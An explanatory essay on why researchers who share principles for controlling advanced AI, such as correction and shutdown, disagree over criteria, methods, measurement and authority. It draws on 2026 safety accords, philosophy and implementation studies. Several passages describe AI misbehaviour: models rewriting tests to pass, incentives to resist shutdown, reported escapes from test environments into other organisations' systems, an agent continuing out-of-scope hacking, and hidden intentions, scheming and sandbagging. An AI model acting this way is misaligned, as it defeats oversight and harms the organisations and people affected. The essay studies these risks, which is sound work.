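# Why AI researchers who agree on principles for controlling advanced AI disagree about implementation

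## What do AI researchers agree on about controlling advanced AI?

Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) broadly agree that people should be able to direct advanced AI systems, correct them when they go wrong, and shut them down. Many also think developers should not build new systems much faster than people learn to understand them. Researchers agree less about practice: which training methods to use, what tests a system should pass, how much evidence is enough, and who has the authority to halt a project. Here, "control" means keeping AI under human direction. The term is also used for a narrower research programme on getting useful work safely out of models that nobody trusts.

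The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, groups AI risks into three categories: misuse by people who intend harm, malfunctions, and systemic risks. Loss of control falls under malfunctions.

### Why advanced AI might be hard to direct

The best-known advanced systems are large language models, which developers make in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then changes the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of these corrections, the network can continue text very well and has learned a good deal about the subjects the text covers.

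The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or writing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check on whether the program runs correctly. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Engineers do not write a model's goals into it. They choose the text, the tasks and the grader, and training produces whatever internal machinery happens to score well. The grader only approximates what the developer wants. If it checks whether a program passes its tests, a model can succeed by rewriting the tests. Even a perfect score leaves doubt about the model's goals, because a model that tries to help and a model that tries to score well behave alike as long as the grader rewards only help. They may behave differently later, on tasks that no one grades.

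A more general argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal over a long period will do worse at it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal. A capable enough planner therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. Researchers dispute how strong this tendency would be in real systems.

Some failures of control have already occurred. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. These were failures to keep a model within bounds rather than cases of a model resisting correction, but both affect whether people can direct the system.

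*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or people in general intend. Researchers differ over which of these groups they mean, and the choice matters because a model that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who is committing fraud. *Corrigibility* means that an AI system lets people correct, retrain or shut it down without resistance. A system with excellent goals might not be corrigible, because it might refuse a shutdown that would do harm. Much of the interest in corrigibility comes from the opposite case, where a system has bad goals but still lets its operators turn it off, which protects developers who have got alignment wrong without knowing it.

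### From a principle to its implementation

A *principle* is a statement of what people should achieve or avoid, but not how to do it, such as "Humans must be able to correct the system." An *implementation question* is about the method, measure, threshold or decision-maker needed to put a principle into effect. Examples include how many failed shutdown tests in a thousand are too many, and whether the developer or a regulator counts the failures.

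The line between principle and implementation is not sharp. A legislator would see "Independent experts must test the system" as a principle, while an engineer would see it as half an implementation. Separating five levels is more useful. The *aim* is what people want to achieve. The *criterion of success* is the condition that would count as achieving it. The *method* is how they try to achieve it. *Measurement* is how anyone finds out whether the system meets the criterion. *Who decides* covers who sets the criterion, who judges the evidence and who can order a stop.

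Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers, and an engineer orders it to stop halfway through a long job. AI researchers largely agree that, in principle, the engineer should be able to stop it.

It is harder to say what counts as accepting correction. An agent told to stop might first finish the step it is on, because breaking off would corrupt a database. Or it might stop at once, but only after spending the previous hour persuading the engineer that no stop order would be necessary. A strict criterion rules out both, because it requires that a corrigible system neither delay obeying the order nor try to influence whether it comes. A looser one allows the system to argue its case, provided that it then obeys. Researchers also differ on scope. Some want a property that would hold for a system far more capable than the engineer, while others are content, for now, with one that holds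 for the models of the next year or two.

To make an agent stop when ordered, a developer might train it on many examples of stopping cleanly. Another design would have the agent treat a stop order as evidence about what people want, so that obeying serves its existing goal. Or the developer might put the off switch where the agent cannot reach it, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its cooperation. Some researchers think that no known method would work on a very capable system, and that the right way to follow the principle is to hold off building one.

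Suppose testers give an AI agent 1,000 stop orders in staged situations and it obeys every one. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000. An agent that failed at that rate and received a million stop orders a year would disobey about 3,000 of them. The calculation assumes that the staged situations resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

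Someone then has to decide whether 3 in 1,000 is good enough, and the engineer's employer, the model's developer, an outside auditor and a government might each claim the final say. They might also disagree about whose orders the agent should obey, which becomes urgent when a thief has the engineer's password.

A choice at one level restricts the choices at the others. A finite number of tests cannot show that an agent will not resist in any situation, so researchers who require this will look for a proof or a way to read the model's internal workings. Those who rely on tests have in effect accepted some rate of failure. Two researchers can therefore argue about methods for years when they actually disagree about the criterion.

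AI researchers usually agree on an aim but not on the criterion for judging whether it has been met. The public statements that researchers, companies and governments have signed fit this pattern fairly well, with one complication.

### Five statements of agreement

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI, followed in September 2025. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* both date from the autumn of 2026. Other texts include the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and a July 2026 statement by employees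 of AI companies.

| Statement | Who signed | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (January 2017) | More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, and many others | 23 principles, including human choice over what to delegate to AI | Criteria, methods, enforcement |
| Center for AI Safety statement (May 2023) | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The priority of extinction risk from AI | How the harm would come about, and every remedy |
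| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Researchers, company founders, campaigners, public figures | That governments should agree on limits by the end of 2026 | Exactly where the limits lie |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Four layers of checks for each company | The standard behind the checks; penalties |
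| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of risks, sharing of incident reports | Common risk limits, deadlines, when to shut a model down |

The organisers at Asilomar kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it, a rule that favours wording few people object to. Under one principle, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Under another, self-improving systems should be "subject to strict safety and control measures". People can sign the second in good faith whether they think a good test suite is strict or that only a mathematical proof is.

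The 2023 statement is narrower still. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and contains nothing about control, correction or alignment. A signatory may be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, or of a system that escapes its operators, and measures against one would do little against the other. The statement is strong evidence that eminent researchers take the danger seriously, but it is hardly evidence that they agree on what to do.

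Signatories of the red lines appeal can also agree that some line should exist while differing enormously over where to draw it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, called setting such lines "a crucial step". The initial supporters listed in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* include Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese model developer Z.ai, and Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to stop such models from being built.

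The White House Accord, which President Trump and the company executives signed on 29 September 2026, is much more definite about who checks whom than the earlier statements. According to Mascellino, it says that each company that trains and deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. The signatories therefore agreed on who decides, or at least who inspects, without settling the criterion. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the internal team and the external auditor are both to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". This seems to mean as the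 company itself intended, so a company with lax controls would pass if they worked exactly as it designed them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The external audits raise the question Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*: "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair where no common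 standard exists.

The Paris Call comes closest to the principle about correction. In the full text, available as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt any model operations "within their control", including those of models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. The declaration sets this aim and suggests methods, such as restrictions, pauses and shutdowns, but it doesn't specify when a company must use the mechanisms or how to test whether they work. The phrase "within their control" limits the promise, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines. A company could also keep the promise with a model that is not corrigible at all, as long as the operator could still halt it.

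Other commitments in the declaration are looser. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Signatories also commit to comply with rigorous safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which leaves those authorities to decide what counts as rigorous. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

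The wording of the Paris call for AI safety and security was still changing as signatures came in. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, one of them Bengio's organisation LawZero. The signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, to which the French and Dutch copies add "verification". The Dutch copy, from a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the company Sakana AI and all civil-society bodies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

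Executives and heads of government signed most of the 2026 commitments, and they had commercial and diplomatic reasons to do so. The 2017 and 2023 statements are better evidence of what researchers believe, but they cover implementation the least.

### Researchers who reject the aims or the worry

People who disagree about implementation accept the aim and think it needs work, but not every AI researcher does. Yann LeCun, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award, signed the Asilomar principles but not the 2023 statement. He regards fears of an AI takeover as far-fetched and expects engineers to make systems controllable as a normal part of making them useful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and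 security engineering. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm companies are already doing with AI to workers and to people whom biased systems misjudge.

All of these critics want people to stay in charge of AI. They question the particular danger, or how much attention and money it deserves. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, disagrees with the aim of keeping people in charge. He has argued that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and need not resist the change.

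## Do researchers share a goal, or only the words for it?

People can sign the same statement about AI and mean different things by it. They can also agree about everything a system does and still argue bitterly over whether it is "aligned". So it makes sense to check that researchers share a goal before asking why they choose different methods to reach it.

### Banning the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a useful test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A disagreement is a *verbal dispute* if it disappears once the parties stop using a word in different senses. He starts from William James's puzzle about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves round too, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it at some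 point. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once people separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

Asking each side to define its terms often fails, because people can use many words perfectly well without being able to define them. Chalmers's method avoids definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead them to agree on the original sentence too. If they find one, the dispute has some substance and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, jurors who disagree over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop that word and still disagree about who held the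 knife, whereas astronomers who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about Pluto once they stop using the word "planet".

When people dispute a question of the form "What is X?", Chalmers replaces X with two terms, X1 and X2, one for each side's answer, and asks whether they disagree about either. The result applies only to the people tested, because another pair might use the same sentence to express a real disagreement.

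The method has limits. Some words may be so basic that nobody can state the dispute without them; Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral word is "good". In law and politics, the word itself can matter, since whether an act counts as "torture" has consequences even among people who agree on what happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, recommends much the same exercise on the website Read the Sequences. He suggests trying to think without the troublesome word or its synonyms, and describing observable behaviour and inner mechanisms instead.

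Chalmers points out that agreement can be verbal too, when people agree with the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. An *incompletely specified agreement* differs slightly in that people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases, as with the order to stop the server agent.

### Testing "alignment" and "human control"

"Alignment" looks like a good candidate for the test. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from the literature up to November 2023. They found that researchers generally share a high-level understanding of value alignment, but their definitions vary and are often shallow, and some papers give none. Some researchers want to match a machine's objective function, the quantity it tries to maximise, to a person's, while others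 write about choosing among social norms. In philosophy, the charge that a dispute is merely verbal "comes with a heavy burden of proof", according to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, because philosophers choose their words with care. The burden is lighter in alignment research because definitions of the central word are often shallow or missing.

Suppose a video site's recommendation system maximises clicks, as its designers intended, and thereby leaves many viewers addicted or politically polarised. One researcher calls the system aligned because it does what its designers wanted. Another calls it misaligned because it harms people. If they stop using the word "aligned", they may find that they agree on both facts, in which case their dispute was verbal. More likely, they will still disagree about something, such as whether AI researchers should work on this harm before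 others. Their dispute was then only partly verbal, and they now know which part to argue about.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds a similar split in how people use the word "misalignment". Some use it for behaviour that departs from a target someone fixed in advance. The evaluation group METR used it this way when it called a hacking episode by OpenAI's agents a "misalignment incident", since one agent had noted that the attack was outside its intended scope and carried on. Others call behaviour misaligned because it turned out to be harmful. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of that year, the system was aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judged by consequences alone would have to relabel it misaligned. Großmann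 warns that the second usage makes "misalignment" a name for any failure rather than a property anyone can test for.

The test gives a different result for "human control" because the term doesn't specify which humans. It could mean that a system's operator can stop it (control1), that its developer can decide how it treats users (control2), or that the public can decide through law what companies may deploy (control3). The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call provide control1 or control2 but do little for control3.

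*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, discusses a case that separates these meanings. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, and sometimes encourage someone who believes they have overturned physics. Developers can train chatbots to push back, which may keep people from becoming isolated in false beliefs and so gradually losing control of their own affairs. But this training also gives developers a way to override the convictions of millions of users, which some researchers would see as a dangerous concentration of power.

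People who disagree about whether the training increases human control can all accept that it increases control2 and reduces the user's say over the tool. They still disagree about who should prevail when a user and a developer want different things. They can state this question without the word "control", so the disagreement is real. Saying that "humans" should stay in charge doesn't settle it, because users and developers are both human.

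### Three ideals with one name

Alignment is a relation, so the word's meaning depends on what is supposed to be aligned and with what. Jha and colleagues observe that researchers differ on both. They describe three ideals, which they don't claim are the only ones.

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that can be measured on a task | The developer's intentions | Its output falls short of fully competent output |
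| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its social setting | An outside moral or social standard | It creates or worsens undesirable social trends |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system tries to bring about | Goals that do not lead it to seize control | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world |

Under the reliability ideal, an arithmetic mistake counts as misalignment, which fits the way many engineers talk about "aligning" a model to follow instructions. Researchers who hold the social ideal may have no complaint about a model's competence but object that a company chose its values without asking anyone, or that a police force used the model. Takeover avoidance was the ideal behind the phrase "AI alignment" when it first appeared, around 2016, although engineers now use the phrase far more widely.

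Differences between ideals can do harm if something can serve one ideal without serving the others. Jha and colleagues argue that this happens and give two reasons.

The first concerns *threat models*, which are accounts of how a harm would come about. These determine what could prevent the harm. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a system for predicting crime learns from biased police records. Others come from a system competently doing the wrong thing. An AI system has to be very capable to take over anything, so work that makes models more capable may increase the danger of a takeover while reducing the harm from errors.

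The other reason is that developers can test whether a model does what they want on a fixed task, but they can't list everything they don't want it to do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were built for hard reasoning, yet they made up facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of questions about people. A similar problem arises when developers train a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. The reasoning looks better, but OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anyone worried about takeover would consider that a setback, even if the model counts as more reliable.

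Jha and colleagues put most weight on the example of *hallucination*, a language model's tendency to present false statements as fact. Reducing it makes a model more reliable and also serves the social ideal, because people will repeat fewer of the model's errors. But a model that has acquired aims its developers would reject needs accurate beliefs about its situation to pursue those aims unnoticed, including whether it is being tested and what its overseers can see. If the work on hallucination makes those beliefs more accurate, the model becomes better at scheming or at *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test.

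Researchers who want exactly the same things could still disagree about this, because they may differ on the probability *p* that the model has such aims. Let Δ*s* be the amount by which fewer hallucinations raise the model's chance of pursuing those aims successfully, and let *L* be the loss from a takeover. The change then adds an expected loss of *p* × Δ*s* × *L*. More accurate answers bring a benefit *B* whatever the model's aims, so the change is worth making if *B* is larger than *p* × Δ*s* × *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is a million times *B* and Δ*s* is one in a thousand. The break-even value of *p* is then also one in a thousand. A researcher who thinks *p* is one in a million should welcome the change, and one who thinks it is one in ten should oppose it.

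How much reducing hallucination would help a model scheme also depends on how developers do it. Teaching the model only to answer "I don't know" more often probably helps little, but teaching it to check its beliefs against the world may help a good deal.

### Do the ideals conflict often enough to matter?

Jha and colleagues firmly reject the objection that one broad concept of alignment covers all three ideals. They argue that if an intervention helps with one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can unify them, just as nothing can be both red all over and green all over.

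That comparison is too strong. A system could be reliable and good for society without seeking power, and most researchers would be delighted to have it. Some of the steps toward such a system conflict, but safety and low weight can also conflict in car design, and that doesn't show that engineers disagree about what a good car is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, shows that one definition of alignment can cover a wide range of cases. The definition comes from the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise when people specify the AI system's objectives wrongly or when the people and the system have different information. Yet LaCroix, too, treats alignment as a class of problems rather than a single challenge, and researchers can share a definition without agreeing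 on which problem to work on first.

Jha and colleagues argue that disagreements about alignment are not only about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they say, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible, which is a belief about facts. This is often true, but someone might accept that a takeover is possible and still think researchers should put the people AI harms today first.

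A more modest objection, which is harder to dismiss, grants that the ideals sometimes conflict but holds that they converge well enough in practice. Removing dangerous or biased material from a model's training data can serve both the social ideal and takeover avoidance with little loss of reliability. Outside evaluation of models also appeals to almost everyone. Jha and colleagues reply that even evaluation involves choosing what to test, because an auditor may test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the public's main worry is discrimination, or the reverse. They also say they have found no positive argument for broad convergence in the published literature.

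The reply about auditors shows that the ideals compete for time and money, but not the bolder claim that work on one damages another. The appeal to missing arguments also counts against both sides, since Jha and colleagues offer no measurements of how often conflicts occur. Both sides could be right, because a few real conflicts would establish that the ideals sometimes compete, while the objectors need only show that such cases are rare or small. Anyone deciding what research to fund needs to know how common and how large these conflicts are.

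Jha and colleagues defend a conceptual paper by arguing that researchers must know what they are looking for before they measure it. They suggest experiments to test how often reducing hallucination also increases the abilities a scheming model would need, and whether understanding its own situation better makes a model better at sandbagging.

A study could answer both by applying about fifty interventions that developers use to the same starting model, each separately. Researchers would score the model before and after each one on ordinary tasks, on social harms such as biased decisions, and on abilities such as recognising a test or evading a monitor. If few interventions moved the scores in opposing directions, and those only slightly, the case for convergence would be strong. If the common interventions regularly did so, funders would have to choose. In either case, the scores would measure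 only what a scheming model could do, and people would still disagree about how likely a model is to scheme.

The closest evidence is about a different conflict. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that two ways of making a model more truthful also weakened its refusal of harmful requests, and that a modified training method reduced the problem. Some conflicts may therefore come from particular techniques rather than from the ideals.

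### "AGI" as an apparent common goal

Researchers also use the same name for different ideas of what they hope to control. Many describe the aim of their field, or the point at which control becomes urgent, as *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusion of consensus", in which a familiar term makes people think they share a goal when they don't.

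Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognise AGI only once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Researchers at Google DeepMind define "competent AGI" as a system that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet this last definition and earn very little. Two people who agree that strict safeguards must be in place "before AGI" might therefore have deadlines years apart in mind.

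Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that the DeepMind researchers' scheme of levels avoids some of the confusion, but they still prefer to drop AGI as the overall goal. They argue that people adopt it because they want one grand aim for the whole field, and that the field would do better with many specific ones. They also think the word is too hyped for careful definitions to fix. They are arguing against AGI as a goal, which is different from using it as a warning sign. But researchers who worry about losing control of very capable systems can also do without the term, by naming the abilities that worry them.

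Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to every contested concept. They cite the argument that disagreement over "privacy" is useful because it lets the idea adapt as technology changes. The same could be true of "human control", as long as nobody mistakes the shared phrase for a settled standard.

### Separate communities

If researchers used the same words for different goals, one might expect them to work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such a division in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed papers as "safety" or "ethics" by counting keywords, and traced who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. A chain of five or fewer collaborations linked only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author,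 compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

The division is less clean than this suggests, since 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the communities. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration would appear in the network whatever the authors worked on.

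Jha and colleagues describe Roytburg and Miller's study as one of citations, but it measures co-authorship, which Roytburg and Miller chose as a sign of active collaboration. Researchers may read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. The study's use of keywords can also hide shared goals. An ethics researcher who writes about "accountability" and a safety researcher who writes about "scalable oversight" may both be asking how people can supervise a complex system, yet they are counted in different camps. Roytburg and Miller recognise this overlap and conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, while Jha and colleagues think calls for unity are premature as long as the ideals conflict. Co-authorship data can't settle that argument, because researchers may share a goal whether or not they write papers together.

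### What principles can and cannot do

Doubts about agreement on principles are older than the current statements. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many resembled the principles of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that medicine could make such principles work because it had four things AI development lacked. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe duties to the patient. They have a long professional history with detailed norms of good conduct. They have proven ways of turning principles into practice. A doctor who breaks the rules can be sued or lose the licence to practise.

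Someone turning "AI should be fair" into a line in a specification must make and justify a new choice at each step. Supporting the principle does not mean supporting those choices, so broad support for the Asilomar principles does not amount to support for any particular test.

Mittelstadt himself defends vague principles on the grounds that people can adapt them to local circumstances, and he thinks people should welcome serious disagreement about ethics rather than eliminate it. Defenders of principles can also point to medicine, which built its institutions slowly and often in response to disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 came after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners. AI development may be at an earlier stage of the same process. Mittelstadt expects that process to be harder for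 AI, because its developers come from many disciplines and work in every sector. The auditors and board committees in the 2026 White House Accord are a small step toward accountability, although no engineer will lose a licence under it.

Another reply is to seek agreement on a procedure rather than on values. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that emerge from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. That might well be easier than agreeing on values, since citizens who disagree about a great deal often accept the result of the same election.

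Mittelstadt's criticism also applies more to some principles than to others. "Fairness" has several mathematical definitions that a system generally cannot satisfy at the same time. The principle that a system stops when its operator orders it to leaves details open, but observers can usually agree on whether a machine stopped.

### When the goal really is shared

Some disagreements are about what AI systems will do, and these remain even when researchers understand each other's terms. Two researchers who both work on takeover avoidance might have the same systems and the same danger in mind. Even if they avoided the words "alignment", "control", "safe" and "AGI", they could still disagree about whether a model that engineers have trained to obey stop orders will keep obeying once it is far more capable than those engineers and has detected that nobody is testing it.

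One researcher may want a mathematical proof that an AI system will behave, while a colleague would rather examine its internal computations. Both want to know before the system is deployed whether it will turn against its operators. They disagree about whether anyone can write down what the proof should establish, and about how far to trust conclusions drawn from the internal computations. Similarly, people who want to slow AI development until safeguards catch up can agree on their reasons but disagree about which measurement should trigger the slowdown. People who fully understand each other can continue to have such disputes because they differ over evidence, risk or incentives.

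## Why do people with the same goal choose different means?

Legal scholars and political scientists studied this problem decades before AI researchers faced it, because legislators often vote for a goal and then argue about how to achieve it.

### What an agreement leaves open

The legal scholar Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that law can work in a society whose members disagree sharply about basic values because they can often leave those disagreements alone. They make what he calls "incompletely theorized agreements", which settle one question and leave others open.

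In the kind of agreement that interests Sunstein most, people agree on a result and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, but not on any deeper theory. One person wants to protect an endangered species because humans have duties to nature, while another hopes it will yield a medicine, and both can support the same rule. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, who served on the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. Breyer said the commission relied on history because its members couldn't work out a rational scheme. Good arguments pointed in opposite directions, he explained, and people who rank crimes by the punishment they deserve produce different lists.

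AI researchers, too, sometimes support the same measure for different reasons. Someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears an AI takeover can both want outsiders to test a particular model before its release.

More often they agree on a principle but not on how it applies. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely specified" agreement. His examples are people who know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and people who favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. He adds that hardly anyone has a complete theory of any subject, one that includes every step from the general view to the concrete conclusion. A researcher can therefore sincerely want AI systems that people can correct, but not have decided how that principle applies to cases like the server agent.

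Sunstein also describes a middle case, in which people share a moderately general principle but disagree about both the theory behind it and how to apply it. Americans may agree that the government can restrict speech only when there is a clear and present danger, yet disagree about why, and about whether the rule protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan. "Independent experts must test advanced AI systems" is such a principle. Its supporters have different harms in mind, so they want different tests.

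These agreements let people act together when they otherwise could not. In the United States, legislators could often create large regulatory agencies only because they had settled on requirements such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". The drawback, as Sunstein points out, is that people who did not make the agreement have to decide what it means. The same happens when heads of government promise AI evaluations "where appropriate" and leave engineers and auditors to work out when that is. In law, a court can eventually rule on what "reasonable" requires, and other courts may have to follow that ruling. No such court interprets the voluntary AI commitments, so each company can settle the details for itself.

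Sunstein's distinction shows what an agreement leaves undecided. It doesn't explain why people then decide differently, or why they sometimes fail to act even when they decide the same way.

### When everyone agrees and little happens

In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works that would create jobs for unemployed people, especially minorities. One plan was to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. The government had set the money aside, local leaders seemed to be in favour, and there was little open conflict. Several years later almost nothing had happened. According to the retrospective *The EDA in Oakland*, the case helped start a field of research on how governments carry out policies.

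Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, a book that first appeared in 1973, traced the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve each step, and they had to keep to their agreements afterwards. Pressman and Wildavsky listed seven reasons why people who support an end may still oppose the means to it, or simply do little to help:

- The means conflict directly with their other commitments.
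- They have no such conflict but prefer other programmes.
- They are busy with other projects at the same time.
- They depend on people who feel no urgency about the project.
- They disagree about who should lead and which organisation should do what.
- They face different legal and procedural requirements.
- They agree but lack the power to help.

In Oakland, some of the agency's staff thought it should help small towns and the countryside instead of cities. The engineers who had to draw up plans for the port had other construction work to finish. Neither group objected to jobs for the unemployed.

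All seven reasons could hold up a safety measure at an AI company. Suppose its staff agree that a team must examine each model's internal computations for signs of deception before the model is released. The team needs computers that the company has already committed to training the next model. Some safety researchers would rather spend the time attacking the model from outside, and the engineers who would build the tools have their own deadline. A cloud provider must grant access to some of the data but is in no hurry. Two departments each believe they should run the check, and the lawyers can't agree whether an outside expert may see the model's weights. The people who care most about the check have no authority to delay the release. The company releases the model without examining it, although nobody there opposed the check or wanted an unsafe model.

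Outsiders who see only the result may conclude that the company was insincere. They may be right, but the failure alone doesn't show it.

### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky also calculated how likely a programme is to succeed. They counted 30 points in Oakland at which someone had to make a decision, and 70 separate agreements that the participants had to reach. If each agreement independently has a probability *p*, the chance of reaching all 70 is *p*^70. Even when *p* is 99%, this is about 49%, so a programme that almost everybody supports at every step is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. At 95% the chance is below 3%, and at 90% it is about 1 in 1,600. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that people should normally expect new programmes to "fail to get off the ground" (quoted in Hayes, 2002, *Can Implementation Work?*).

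Governments complete programmes far more often than this calculation suggests. In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, Bowen (1982) revised it to allow for agreements that depend on one another and for people who ask again after hearing "no". These changes make success look markedly more likely. Bowen therefore advised persisting, combining several approvals into a package, starting a bandwagon, or reducing the policy to something that needs fewer approvals.

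These tactics could greatly improve the odds. If a programme needs 70 agreements and each has an independent 90% chance, its chance of success is 1 in 1,600. If the organisers can ask a second time after every refusal, with the same independent chance, each agreement becomes 99% likely and the whole programme about 49% likely to succeed. A third attempt raises that to 93%. If the organisers instead combine the 70 decisions into seven packages, each as likely to pass as a single decision was, the chance is 48%. A bandwagon might leave the first ten agreements at 90% but raise each of the others to 99.9% once those ten are in place, which would give the programme about a 33% chance. Halving the number of agreements helps much less, raising the chance to only 2.5%.

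AI companies may have adopted safety policies partly because their competitors had. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order doesn't prove that one policy caused the next, but employees can more easily argue for a safety measure when a competitor has already adopted one.

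Staff can propose a safety check again next quarter, but they can't recall a model whose weights the company has published in the meantime. This limit on persistence matters more for AI than for a hangar.

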